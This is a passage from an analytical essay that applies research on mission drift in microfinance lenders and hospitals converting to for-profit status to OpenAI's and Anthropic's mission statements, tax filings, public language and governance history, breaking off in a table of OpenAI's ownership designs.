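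*Impact of the Increasing Adoption of a Commercial Approach on Microfinance Institutions* uses self-reported figures from 2,102 lenders in 114 countries from 2002 to 2016. A commercial approach was associated with more borrowers but also with larger loans relative to national income per head, which the study interprets as drift. The commercial approach made no significant difference to financial performance. The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because Mersland and Strøm asked whether the whole industry had moved upmarket, while the later study examined what happens when lenders become more commercial.

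Unlike those two studies, *From NGOs to banks* (D'Espallier, Goedecke and colleagues, 2016) isolates the moment of conversion. It covers 66 charities that became shareholder-owned lenders, mainly by comparing each one with its own past. The lenders' income as a percentage of the money they had lent, a rough measure of their interest rates, fell from 39.5 to 33.6 per cent. After allowing for a general decline, the researchers attributed 3.9 percentage points of that fall to conversion. The lenders also gained customers. But their average loan rose from $566 to $1,368, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review, and D'Espallier and colleagues say that they cannot rule out mission drift. The larger loans are the strongest sign of possible drift, but they also helped to make the lower interest rates possible, which were the main benefit to clients.

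Mersland, who also worked on this study, gave the magazine two explanations. The lenders might have moved to wealthier clients, or better funding might have let them offer the same clients loans that suited their needs.

### What a rising average can hide

Armendáriz and Szafarz (2011), in *On Mission Drift in Microfinance Institutions*, argue that loan size does not show whether a lender is abandoning the poor or helping more of them. Suppose a lender has 1,000 poor clients who borrow $100 each. The lender loses $10 a year on each loan, and a donor covers the $10,000 loss. Better-off clients want to borrow $500 each, and the lender would earn $5 a year from each of them.

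The lender might replace 400 of its poor clients with 200 better-off ones. It would then lend $160,000 to 800 people, an average of $200 each. The remaining poor clients would cost it $6,000 and the better-off ones would earn it $1,000, so it would have $5,000 of the donor's money left over.

The lender might instead keep all its poor clients and add 400 better-off ones. It would earn $2,000 from them, enough to cover the losses on 200 more poor clients. It would then have $320,000 on loan to 1,600 people, and the average loan would again be $200.

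The average loan doubles whether the lender deserts 400 poor people or reaches 200 more. It would also double if the original 1,000 clients repaid on time and the lender then let each borrow $200, known as progressive lending. Armendáriz and Szafarz count only deserting poor clients as mission drift.

Mersland and Strøm suggest two other measures for future studies: the average loan to new customers and the percentage of clients below a poverty line. The first would help to identify progressive lending, since new customers would still start with small loans. The second would not help with the harder case, where the difference is in how many poor people the lender serves. The percentage is 75 whether the lender keeps 600 poor clients out of 800 or has 1,200 out of 1,600.

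Armendáriz and Szafarz express the lender's aim as maximising

N₁ + δN₂,

where N₁ is the number of poor clients, N₂ is the number of better-off ones, and δ, between 0 and 1, is how much a better-off client counts towards the mission. If δ is 0, the lender cares only about the poor and takes better-off clients only when they bring in money to serve more poor ones. If δ is 1, every client counts equally, and the lender serves whichever group takes less of its capital per person, even if that leaves it with no poor clients at all. Outsiders can see the loans but not δ, although a lender's stated mission gives some indication of it.

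A lender's average loan also depends on where it works. A lender that has already reached most of the poor people in its region can grow only by serving others, which raises its average loan without reducing its lending to the poor. Armendáriz and Szafarz point out that income per head in Latin America was nearly three times the Asian figure, so larger loans were to be expected there. Even within Asia, lenders with different aims can have average loans too similar to show which is more faithful to the poor. In 2007 the average loan was $188 at BRAC in Bangladesh, which gives poverty reduction as its main mission, and $199 at Spandana in India, which aims to be a leading provider of financial services.

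### Hospitals that became for-profit

American nonprofit hospitals usually convert to for-profit ownership after years of weak finances, often as a last resort before closing, so a simple before-and-after comparison would mix up the effects of new ownership, earlier decline and fresh money. Karen Joynt, John Orav and Ashish Jha tried to separate these effects in a 2014 study by comparing 237 converting hospitals with others of similar size and teaching status in the same markets.

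The Incidental Economist's *What happens when hospitals flip to for-profit status?* reports that profit margins improved by 2.2 per cent at hospitals that converted and 0.4 per cent at those that did not. Neither death rates nor the proportions of poor and minority patients changed meaningfully. In Harvard Gazette's *Hospitals converting to for-profit status show better financial health* (2014), Jha called the focus on ownership "a distraction" for anyone trying to improve hospital care.

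Part of the financial gain may have been ordinary recovery, because the converting hospitals started with lower margins than the comparison group. The reassuring result on poor patients does not cover charity care, where drift would be most likely. The researchers used data from Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people. They had no reliable measure of charity care and said they could not rule out a fall in it. *Hospital For-Profit Conversion Doesn't Mean Lower Quality, Study Finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, explains that they looked at only the two years before and the two years after conversion. Research on conversions in the 1990s had generally found higher death rates, but that was before national programmes began to monitor hospital quality.

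Herpfer, Lin and Maturana (2024), in *Corporate Behavior When Running the Firm for Stakeholders*, followed 5,064 hospitals from 1991 to 2019, of which 509 converted. Because struggling hospitals are the ones that convert, they used differences in state law to separate the effect of conversion from the effect of the troubles that led to it. Hospitals are less likely to convert in states that require approval from the attorney general or another agency. The method assumes that these laws affect hospitals only by discouraging conversion. Herpfer and colleagues checked several ways that assumption might fail, including lobbying and changes in local competition, and found little sign of a problem.

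Their results are much less reassuring. Conversion reduced spending on emergency departments, which are a major source of charity care. It also reduced days of care for patients on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, and increased the number of surgical intensive-care beds, which are profitable. Overall profit did not clearly rise, partly because donations and grants fell. In areas with a single hospital, conversion had no detectable effect on local death rates.

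The estimated cut in emergency spending is too large to take literally, though its direction is more believable. Spending falls by an estimated $55,000 a bed for each increase of one standard deviation in a hospital's likelihood of being for-profit, but the average hospital spent only about $40,000 a bed. Going from certainly nonprofit to certainly for-profit is an increase of at least two standard deviations, which implies a cut of at least $110,000 a bed. Herpfer and colleagues suggest that the estimate reflects hospitals in severe financial trouble, but those hospitals would have needed to spend nearly three times the average to cut that much.

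The two studies' findings about poor patients differ, but both could be right. In 2017 Medicaid paid hospitals about 87 cents for every dollar that treatment cost, so a hospital trying to save money had a reason to treat fewer Medicaid patients. A study based mainly on Medicare records could easily miss such a drop.

Another comparison shows that the choice of indicator can determine whether ownership appears to make a difference to the poor. *Patient Outcomes and Nurse Understaffing in For-Profit Hospitals* finds no statistically significant difference between for-profit and nonprofit hospitals in Medicaid's share of inpatient days, but it finds that uncompensated care, which is treatment that nobody pays for, takes up a significantly larger share at the nonprofits.

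Herpfer and colleagues also suggest why the nonprofits had behaved differently. The services that hospitals cut after conversion were ones they had needed to provide to keep their federal tax exemption. On this account, the nonprofits served the poor at least partly because they would have lost money by stopping, and conversion removed that incentive. In a smaller set of hospitals, conversion also made the board 37.5 percentage points less likely to include a doctor.

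Research on private equity firms, which buy companies to raise their profits, has found more serious harm. A study published in September 2025 found that deaths among Medicare patients in emergency departments rose after such firms bought the hospitals. Applied Radiology's *Study Links Private Equity Hospital Acquisitions to Higher Emergency Department Mortality* (2025) gives the sample as 49 hospitals and more than a million emergency visits. According to Harvard Medical School, the researchers think cuts in staff and pay are the likely cause. This evidence is about one kind of owner, not conversion in general, because a private equity firm can buy a hospital that is already for-profit. Herpfer and colleagues found that private equity backed only a fifth of conversions.

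### Applying this to AI companies

A loan to a poor farmer clearly serves a microfinance lender's mission. OpenAI's aim of making AGI benefit all of humanity and Anthropic's of developing AI responsibly have no agreed unit of measurement. Outsiders could count a company's spending on safety research, the people who use its products free or the research it publishes, but each measure has the same weakness as loan size. If a laboratory's safety spending rises from $20 million out of total spending of $100 million to $100 million out of $1 billion, the amount grows fivefold but the share halves, so the company and its critics can each cite a figure in their favour. Which figure matters depends on whether the danger grows with the size of the company, which can't be determined from its accounts.

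OpenAI justifies ordinary shares much as the lender justifies taking better-off clients, by arguing that commercial business is supposed to pay for more of the mission. A lender can support that argument by showing that it serves more poor people than before. OpenAI would have to say which activity its commercial income is meant to expand, so that outsiders could check whether it had grown. The Foundation's $167 billion stake is not evidence of such growth, because it measures what the Foundation might be able to spend, not what anyone has received.

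The hospital researchers could also compare hundreds of conversions with hospitals that stayed nonprofit. OpenAI is a single conversion with no close match. Anthropic is a poor comparison because it was a company from the start and competes directly with OpenAI. Even among hospitals, rivals were an imperfect comparison group. Herpfer and colleagues found that when one hospital converted, nearby nonprofits had more emergency visits and higher emergency costs. In an industry with only a few leading companies, a change at one is likely to affect what the others do, so researchers can't use them to estimate what would have happened without it.

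The sizes of the hospital effects don't carry over to AI companies either, because most of those hospitals were in financial trouble, whereas investors were competing to put money into OpenAI. The pattern of the cuts may be more useful. Converted hospitals cut back on patients and services that lost money and expanded some that made it. If AI companies behave similarly, drift should appear first in work that costs money and delays revenue, such as long safety tests before a release, while popular products keep improving. This prediction still needs testing, and the hospital studies are only weak evidence for it.

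Some harms from AI may also take longer to appear than the two years that Joynt and colleagues allowed. Emergency departments see enough deaths for researchers to detect a modest rise across a million visits, but a disaster caused by an AI system might happen only once, after years in which careless and careful companies had equally clean records. Unsafe staffing would give an earlier warning. In the nursing study, 71 per cent of nurses at for-profit hospitals said their staffing was unsafe, compared with 54 per cent at nonprofits. An AI company's safety staff could answer much the same question every year.

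## Mission statements and public language over time

AI companies publish nothing like a lender's loan records, but they have published many statements of their purpose, and people who allege drift often start by comparing an old statement with a new one. This comparison can show what a company led donors, staff and regulators to expect at a given date, but not whether anyone acted on the words. Dina (2026), in *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second*, reports that Altman told Vanity Fair the mission would come before the share price, and that if the price drops, "then it falls". Outsiders can't check that promise until the shares trade, so for now it shows only what Altman wanted people to believe.

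OpenAI has also used several statements of its purpose at once, and they don't match. Critics and defenders can each support their view of whether the mission has drifted by choosing which two statements to compare.

### OpenAI's founding texts

When OpenAI was announced in 2015, its stated goal was to advance digital intelligence in whatever way would probably help humanity most, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter in which legal experts, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees opposed the restructuring, also quotes the announcement's next sentence, which says that researchers with no financial obligations can focus better on doing good. Read literally, that makes freedom from financial pressure a means of doing good.

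The certificate of incorporation, dated 8 December 2015, is much drier than the announcement. OpenAI attached a copy to the *Initial Registration Form* (2017) it filed to register as a charity in California. The specific purpose is to fund "research, development and distribution of technology related to" artificial intelligence. OpenAI is not to serve anyone's private gain, and its property is "irrevocably dedicated" to its purposes. The certificate does not contain the words "safe", "humanity" or "artificial general intelligence", or any promise about financial return. But on the form itself, which California's regulator received in August 2017, OpenAI described its work in the language of the announcement, including the phrase on financial return.

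OpenAI's current mission statement, "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", is in neither founding text. It appeared in the 2018 Charter, and OpenAI later added it to its certificate of incorporation. Not for Private Gain quotes it from the certificate as amended in April 2020, which kept the ban on private gain.

Those who claim continuity tend to treat this later sentence as if it dated from 2015. OpenAI did so after the recapitalisation, when it claimed to have kept the same mission since its founding. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) assured California of its "ongoing commitment to its founding principles". The Delaware Department of Justice, a regulator, did the same in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), which describes OpenAI as incorporated in 2015 with the mission of ensuring that AGI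 benefits everyone, "including through the safe development and distribution" of it. The original certificate mentions development and distribution, but not AGI or safety. The claim of continuity is partly right, because the broad aim of benefiting everyone has been there from the start. The disagreement is about the more specific promises that once accompanied that aim.

### The Charter

The Charter is a short list of the principles by which OpenAI says it will pursue its mission. In it, OpenAI says it will try to build safe and beneficial AGI itself, but will "also consider our mission fulfilled" if its work helps others to do so. Building AGI is therefore a means to the mission, which OpenAI could in theory fulfil by helping a rival. But The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (April 2018) said that developing AGI was now the mission.

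The principles come under four headings: sharing the benefits broadly, long-term safety, technical leadership and cooperation. The best-known principle, under safety, is a promise OpenAI made because it feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

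OpenAI's Charter promises to stop competing with another project under certain conditions. This would be a very unusual promise for an ordinary company, and it would be very hard to prove that OpenAI had broken it. The other project has to be ahead, close to success, careful about safety and committed to the right values, and the Charter names no outside judge of these conditions. If a rival announced that it was eighteen months from AGI, OpenAI could doubt the forecast or the rival's values and keep competing without contradicting the Charter.

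The pledge was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026. The terms of the recapitalisation tie the new company to the Charter. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the company to publish the Charter and describes it as the principles the company "will use", while the Delaware Department of Justice lists using those principles among OpenAI's commitments. In a September 2026 update, Not for Private Gain (2026) asked OpenAI to confirm that it still stands by the pledge and describe any preparations to carry it out.

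OpenAI's second list, *Our principles*, dates from April 2026 and has five items, one of which is "Adaptability". In that item, the company says it expects to update its positions as it learns more and promises to be open about "when, how, and why" its principles change. The promise is useful because an unexplained change would now break it. But by announcing in advance that it will revise its principles, OpenAI has also made any particular revision harder to call a departure.

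In the Charter, OpenAI said it would probably publish less of its research because of safety and security concerns. In its tax filing for the same year, it dropped its wish to share its plans and capabilities openly. OpenAI explained this change publicly, though its reason may have been convenient as well as sincere.

### The tax filings

American charities file a yearly return, Form 990, with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), in which they briefly describe their mission or main activities. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) collects OpenAI's descriptions for 2016 to 2024. The nine filings contain six versions.

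| Filing for | What OpenAI changed |
|---|---|
| 2016 | First version. The goal is to advance digital intelligence so as to benefit "humanity as a whole", "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". OpenAI wants to "help the world build safe AI technology", spread the benefits widely and evenly, work within "a larger community" and share its plans openly. |
| 2017 | Nothing |
| 2018 | Dropped the larger community and the open sharing of plans |
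| 2019 | Nothing |
| 2020 | Dropped "as a whole" after "humanity" |
| 2021 | The goal of advancing digital intelligence became a mission to "build general-purpose artificial intelligence". Instead of helping the world build safe AI, OpenAI would "develop and responsibly deploy" it. |
| 2022 | Added "safely" before "benefits humanity" |
| 2023 | Nothing |
| 2024 | Cut everything except one sentence, on ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity" |

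The word "safely" was in OpenAI's mission statement for less time than some of the coverage suggested. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reported that it was in every filing until OpenAI removed it, but the versions listed in the same article include it only for 2022 and 2023. The phrase "safe AI technology" was in all eight filings before the one for 2024. So OpenAI did remove a longstanding reference to safety, but the headlines were about the newer word "safely".

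The filing for 2024 also dropped the phrase about financial return and the aim of making AI's benefits "as widely and evenly distributed as possible". Critics have focused more on the removal of "safely", but losing the distribution aim may matter more. If AGI made everyone on Earth $100 richer and a few thousand shareholders $1 billion richer each, it would benefit all of humanity, but very unevenly. The Charter still has a commitment to broadly distributed benefits.

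One change, however, brought the mission statement on OpenAI's tax form closer to what its opponents say the mission has always been. From 2021 to 2023 the statement made building AI the mission itself, but the 2024 version doesn't. *Not for Private Gain* argues that building AGI is only one way of pursuing OpenAI's purpose, and bases this on the same sentence that OpenAI has now put on the form.

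### What the deletions changed

Ebrahim, who drew wide attention to the missing word, regards the deletion as significant because charities use these forms, which the IRS makes public, to signal their missions, and because the change coincided with OpenAI's move towards profit. Ebrahim's stronger argument is that it will be hard to hold either board accountable for safety if neither the Foundation's mission nor the company's mentions it. Ebrahim blames OpenAI's board for abandoning its safety mission and the two attorneys general for letting that happen.

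The defence is that shortening a summary on a tax form changes no legal duty. The duties of OpenAI's directors come from the certificate, and the California Attorney General defines the mission as the one "currently codified" there. The company needs the nonprofit's written approval to change the mission in its own charter, and the nonprofit must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before agreeing. The memorandum requires no such notice about the tax form. Gioino quotes OpenAI's own explanation, which is that it "rephrased" the mission and changed the words "to serve the same goal".

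The form has some legal weight, as Willison points out, because the IRS can use the mission statement on it to judge whether a charity is keeping to its mission and deserves its tax exemption. Altman also signed the return under penalty of perjury. But tax exemption is separate from what directors owe the public.

The rest of the return weakens the case further. In its longer account of OpenAI's activities, the *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* still refers to the importance of AI that "safely benefits humanity" and describes the committee OpenAI set up in 2024 to oversee safety. An organisation trying to erase safety from its purpose would probably not have left the old wording a page later. OpenAI also reported significant changes to its governing documents, so the return alone can't show that its duties stayed the same, and the certificate has to be checked for that.

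The agreements with the two states added a duty for the company's directors to consider only the mission, not the shareholders' financial interests, in safety and security matters. Ebrahim acknowledges this duty, but the mission it refers to doesn't mention safety. That omission usually makes no difference, since AGI that caused a catastrophe would not benefit all of humanity, but it could matter in smaller cases. Suppose a product helps 100 million people and seriously harms a thousand. Directors could argue that it benefits humanity on the whole, but they would find it harder to argue that it does so safely. Ebrahim's point about accountability has some force here, although Delaware's description of the mission refers to safe development, which a regulator could cite in reply.

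The phrase on financial return is a different case because the company's structure changed too. In April 2023, OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023) warned the members of an OpenAI affiliate that the company "may never make a profit" and that its duty to the mission came first. Under terms like those, OpenAI could still defend describing itself as unconstrained by a need for financial return. Since the recapitalisation, the company's directors have had to weigh shareholders' financial interests in everything except safety and security. Altman signed the 2024 tax return on 17 November 2025, less than three weeks after that change. The return uses the shorter mission statement, although the old structure was still in place in 2024.

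OpenAI's deletion of the phrase on financial return is stronger evidence of drift than its deletion of "safely", on which critics have built much of their case. No legal duty concerning safety is known to have ended when "safely" was dropped, whereas the phrase on financial return was dropped just as investors gained a stronger claim. Whether dropping that phrase amounts to drift depends on whether independence from investors was part of OpenAI's purpose or only a means to it. The 2015 announcement suggests it was more likely a means.

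### Anthropic's purpose clause

Anthropic has never been a charity, so it does not file a mission statement each year. Its certificate of incorporation states its purpose, and Zach Stein-Perlman obtained the successive versions from the State of Delaware. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* focuses mainly on what they reveal about the company's trust. Willison (2026) compares the purpose clauses in a short post. The 2021 clause says Anthropic will "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI" for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Every later version up to 2024 ends instead with "for the long term benefit of humanity". Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* and its 2026 prospectus give the same purpose in almost the same words.

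The change is small, but it alters which decisions the company could defend. Almost any better AI model provides technological improvement, while the goal of long-term benefit gives directors a reason to accept a short-term setback, such as a delayed release.

Willison finds Anthropic's documents much less interesting than OpenAI's. But OpenAI had to restate its mission every year and Anthropic did not, so it would be unfair to conclude that Anthropic has been steadier. In their certificates alone, each organisation is known to have reworded its purpose once in its early years, and OpenAI made the larger change.

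OpenAI's clause also describes an outcome, which OpenAI could meet without building anything, while Anthropic's describes an activity and how it should be done. If Anthropic decided that advanced AI was too dangerous to develop and stopped, it would arguably be acting for humanity's benefit while abandoning the purpose in its certificate. The founders seem not to have expected that conflict. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) reports their belief that safety goes "hand in hand" with commercial success, and that Anthropic can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales. Given that purpose, commercial growth is hardly evidence of drift. The requirement Anthropic could breach is to act "responsibly", which the clause does not define.

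### Counting the words on OpenAI's website

Charters and tax forms are a tiny part of what a company publishes. In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) studied how OpenAI used "ethics", "safety" and related words across a much larger set of public documents. The set covers December 2015 to July 2025 and contains 454 documents: 424 articles from OpenAI's website and 30 research publications that OpenAI wrote or co-wrote.

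The researchers grouped related words into 75 concepts, so that "safe", "safely" and "safety" counted as one, and used a program to count each concept by year. A second program sorted recurring phrases into clusters by meaning, which the researchers labelled by hand. They also read the documents that mentioned ethics to see how the word was used.

Some form of "ethics" appears in only 16 of the 424 web articles (3.8 per cent), and 11 of those use it only once. The article that uses it most announces the hiring of a compliance officer whose previous job title at Uber included the word. Of the 52 research articles that OpenAI had tagged "Ethics & Safety", only seven mention ethics in the text. "Safety" is far more common. The counts below are for the web articles, and the last row totals the nine terms the researchers tracked most closely.

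| Term | 2016 | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 (to July) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 13 | 121 | 64 | 384 | 687 | 322 |
| Risk | 2 | 19 | 45 | 203 | 386 | 199 |
| Alignment | 0 | 5 | 57 | 37 | 40 | 18 |
| Ethics | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| All nine terms | 30 | 192 | 195 | 850 | 1,357 | 675 |

Mentions of safety on OpenAI's website rose more than fiftyfold between 2016 and 2024, but Wilfley and colleagues don't adjust these counts for how much OpenAI published each year. If the website carried 50,000 words of new text in 2016 and 2 million in 2024, the rate would have gone from 2.6 mentions per 10,000 words to 3.4, a small increase. If it carried 500,000 words in 2024, the rate that year would have been nearly 14. The study doesn't include yearly word totals, so we can't tell which is closer to the truth.

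Safety made up 43 per cent of all uses of the nine terms in 2016, 63 per cent in 2019 and 51 per cent in 2024, although the 2016 figure is based on only 30 uses and could easily have been different. The nine terms grew roughly together, as they would if OpenAI were simply publishing more, and safety did not steadily displace the others. The number of news articles that OpenAI tagged "Safety" is consistent with this. It rose from two in 2022 to 13 in 2023, then fell to 10 in 2024, while mentions of safety nearly doubled.

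Word counts also combine different meanings of the same word. "Policy" appears 143 times in 2017, mostly as a technical term for the rule by which an AI system chooses its actions. Only later does it refer to regulation and company rules. Some of the 2019 peak in "safety" comes from Safety Gym, a software environment that OpenAI released that year. In 2023 and 2024, the name of a board committee also added to the count for "safety".

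Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI "absorbed" ethics into safety and increasingly leaves out the vocabulary of ethics. They also conclude that their results show significant ethics-washing, which means using ethical language to protect a reputation without accepting any real constraint. Their counts don't support the claim of a growing omission. The word "ethics" does not appear on the website from 2015 to 2018 and peaks at seven uses in 2024, so there was never much ethics language for safety to absorb. A preference for "safety" is also consistent with OpenAI's founding language, since its first tax filing mentioned safe AI but not ethics.

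Their comparison between audiences is more convincing. "Ethics" appears in 17.2 per cent of the 180 research publications they checked, over four times the rate for web articles, and two of the three papers that use it most have outside co-authors. OpenAI evidently chose different words for academics and for the public. Because it used both vocabularies at the same time, its choice of words is a poor guide to what it cares about.

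More talk of safety could mean that OpenAI was paying more attention to it, or equally that the company had more people to reassure after ChatGPT, released in late 2022, brought it customers, regulators and lawsuits. A company could publish the same 687 words whether or not it was sincere. Judging its sincerity would require comparing the words with its decisions, for example by checking whether OpenAI delayed a release when its tests found a problem. Wilfley and colleagues recommend that future research compare statements with technical practice, but they don't do this in their own study.

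OpenAI's tax filings came to mention safety less, while its website mentioned it more. OpenAI used "safely" once and "safe" once in its mission line for 2022 and 2023, and neither in the line for 2024. On the website, mentions of safety rose more than tenfold from 2022 to 2024. The dates don't match exactly, because OpenAI filed the return for 2024 in November 2025, after the study's documents end. But safety remained prominent on the website after that. The public policy agenda that OpenAI (2026) published in June lists safety first among its priorities.

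OpenAI's website emphasises safety more than its tax forms do, but this is weak evidence about its priorities in either direction, because each text suits its readers. The short mission line in the tax forms matches the certificate, which is reason enough for a lawyer to prefer it, and the website addresses people who want to know whether the products are dangerous.

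## OpenAI: from nonprofit laboratory to public benefit corporation

OpenAI's decisions about its structure, money and computers are better evidence of its priorities than its choice of words. Much of the evidence comes from people who fell out with one another, several of whom have now given their accounts under oath.

### The founders' dispute

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a nonprofit. Its founders included Sam Altman, Elon Musk, the software engineer Greg Brockman and the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever. Musk gave it $38 million over several years, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

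The founders began to think about profit because of the cost of computers. In a timeline published during its legal fight with Musk, OpenAI says its work in early 2017 on a program for playing the video game Dota showed that AGI would take billions of dollars' worth of computing. That July, Sutskever wrote that AGI could probably be built with "less than $10B in hardware", a ceiling more than 250 times what Musk gave in total. OpenAI chose which emails to publish, but Sutskever wrote this one before the founders fell out, so OpenAI didn't make up the need for capital afterwards as an excuse.

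By the autumn the founders were discussing a for-profit company that could attract investors and give staff a stake. Brockman and Sutskever proposed giving Musk a bare majority of the shares and taking 11 per cent each themselves, according to Local News Matters, which covered Brockman's testimony at the 2026 trial. The founders never adopted the proposal, and they split over who would be in charge.

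Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports Altman's testimony that Musk wanted a controlling stake or a merger with Tesla, and wanted control to pass to his children when he died. Emails from the time support the part about control. In *OpenAI Email Archives*, a collection of messages released through the lawsuit, Sutskever and Brockman tell Musk in September 2017 that they are afraid he will end up with absolute control over AGI. They also ask Altman why he is so keen to be chief executive.

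Musk left the board in 2018. He told the jury that he left after the others decided to start a for-profit and would not give him a fair share of it, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with his claim that he was defending a charity, because a charity has no shares to give.

### Brockman's journal

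Brockman kept a private journal during these months, which Musk's lawyers obtained. In August or September 2017 (reports differ) he asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" On 6 November he and Altman assured Musk that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit. *Musk vs. Altman* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes what Brockman wrote after that meeting, "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie" (a B-corp here is a for-profit company with a social purpose). In another entry that month, which AIChief prints at length, he wrote that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit" from Musk by converting it without him, and that doing so would be "pretty morally bankrupt".

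Brockman's private journal is better evidence of what he thought in 2017 than his testimony nine years later, when he held shares worth almost $30 billion. The journal is good evidence that he doubted he could honestly give Musk the assurance and that he had thought about getting rich. He testified that he had meant a billion dollars would make the "blood, sweat and tears" worthwhile.

The entries are weaker evidence that OpenAI abandoned its purpose. Brockman was worried about deceiving Musk, which is a different wrong from failing the public. OpenAI also didn't become a B-corp three months later. It set up its for-profit arm in March 2019, sixteen months after the meeting, and kept the nonprofit in control. In the sentence about stealing, Brockman wrote that converting without Musk would be wrong, which is ambiguous evidence of a plan to do it.

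In *The truth Elon left out* (2026), OpenAI accuses Musk of cherry-picking from the journal. It also complains that his court filing described him as wanting OpenAI to remain "essentially philanthropic", when his fuller remarks in 2017 were about moving from a nonprofit to a "B-corp" or a "C-corp" (an ordinary company). OpenAI had just as much reason as Musk to quote selectively. After two weeks of testimony, Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reported that nobody had yet produced conclusive evidence.

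### The capped-profit company

Microsoft invested $1 billion in the capped-profit company in 2019. A $10 billion deal in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out, brought Microsoft's total to $13 billion.

Microsoft's original licence covered only technology short of AGI, and the nonprofit's board was to decide when OpenAI had reached AGI. Investors' returns were also capped. Investors could therefore make large profits from chatbots, but AGI and any profit above the cap would belong to the nonprofit. With those two terms in place, the for-profit arm is fairly easy to defend as a new way to pursue the original mission.

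Musk's lawyers argued that OpenAI moved its staff and intellectual property into the new company and left the nonprofit as a "shell". Their lead lawyer, Steven Molo, compared it to a museum gift shop that takes over the museum and sells the Picassos. Sam Brunson, a professor of nonprofit law whom Roytburg interviewed, disagreed because charities may own profitable businesses and this one kept the financial upside. Brunson overstated how much it kept, since investors and staff had a claim on the profits up to their limits. Molo's comparison is also imperfect, because a museum exists to show pictures, but keeping researchers on a charity's payroll was never OpenAI's purpose.

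Musk also told the court that the 2023 Microsoft deal removed the limits on profit. Placing the change in 2023 helped him argue that he had sued in time. But OpenAI kept a capped-profit structure until 2025, although the amount investors could earn before reaching their caps had grown with every funding round.

### November 2023

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with it. Four of its six members made the decision: Sutskever, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and the technology executive Adam D'Angelo. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned the same day. Microsoft offered to hire both men and anyone who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, then signed a letter threatening to leave. Within five days Altman was reinstated and Toner, McCauley and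 Sutskever lost their board seats.

The board told staff almost nothing about its reasons at the time. Sutskever gave some of them in a sworn deposition in October 2025. He had written a 52-page memo to the independent directors accusing Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. Most of the supporting material came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and Sutskever had not checked some of it with the people it concerned. Toner and McCauley also gave evidence about the decision at the trial, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* (2026) reports that former directors criticised Altman's honesty and integrity.

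Toner and McCauley knew firsthand what Altman had told the board, but they also had a reason to justify a decision that had cost them their positions. Sutskever and Murati have since founded AI companies that compete with OpenAI. These interests could bias their accounts, but their complaints are similar, and Sutskever wrote his down before he founded his company.

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The summary OpenAI published in March 2024 attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to worries about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. If that is right, the directors' reason for firing Altman was not that they thought OpenAI had already abandoned its mission. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* nevertheless takes his return as a sign that OpenAI may have drifted substantially by then.

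The events suggest that the nonprofit's legal right to dismiss the chief executive gave it little control when nearly all the staff were prepared to leave. The dispute over the chief executive's candour also matters for control, because part-time directors can't judge whether a company is serving its mission if they can't rely on what its chief executive tells them.

### The plan to end nonprofit control

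In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. The nonprofit would receive shares in the corporation, hire its own staff and pay for charitable work in fields such as health, education and science.

The following April, twelve former employees asked the court hearing Musk's case to accept a brief opposing the plan. They said OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly told staff that the nonprofit's control was critical to the mission, and had cited it to recruit people who might otherwise have gone elsewhere. They argued that giving up that control would violate the mission.

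The former employees are very good witnesses to what OpenAI told its recruits, because they were recruits themselves. They knew much less about why the board wanted to change the structure in 2024, since most had left by then. One of them, Todor Markov, had joined Anthropic, a competitor, which is a possible source of bias. But any who still owned OpenAI shares were opposing a change that its supporters expected to make those shares more attractive to investors.

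OpenAI withdrew the plan in May 2025 and said the nonprofit would stay in control. The American Bazaar attributes the reversal to criticism from civic leaders and former employees. SiliconANGLE (2025) says OpenAI did it to win the approval of the attorneys general. Both explanations can be true, because the critics had spent months lobbying the attorneys general.

The episode weakens one part of OpenAI's case for the plan. OpenAI had argued that investors providing this much money wanted conventional shares, but it had not shown that they also needed the nonprofit to give up control. Evidently they didn't, since OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 while the nonprofit still appointed every director.

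### The recapitalisation and the share sale

OpenAI completed the revised reorganisation on 28 October 2025. The table compares OpenAI's four designs for dividing power and money, including the one it dropped.

| Design | Who controls the business | What investors can earn | What the nonprofit can receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit, 2015 | The nonprofit's board | Nothing | Everything |
| Capped-profit company, 2019 | The nonprofit's board | Up to a fixed limit | Everything above the limits |
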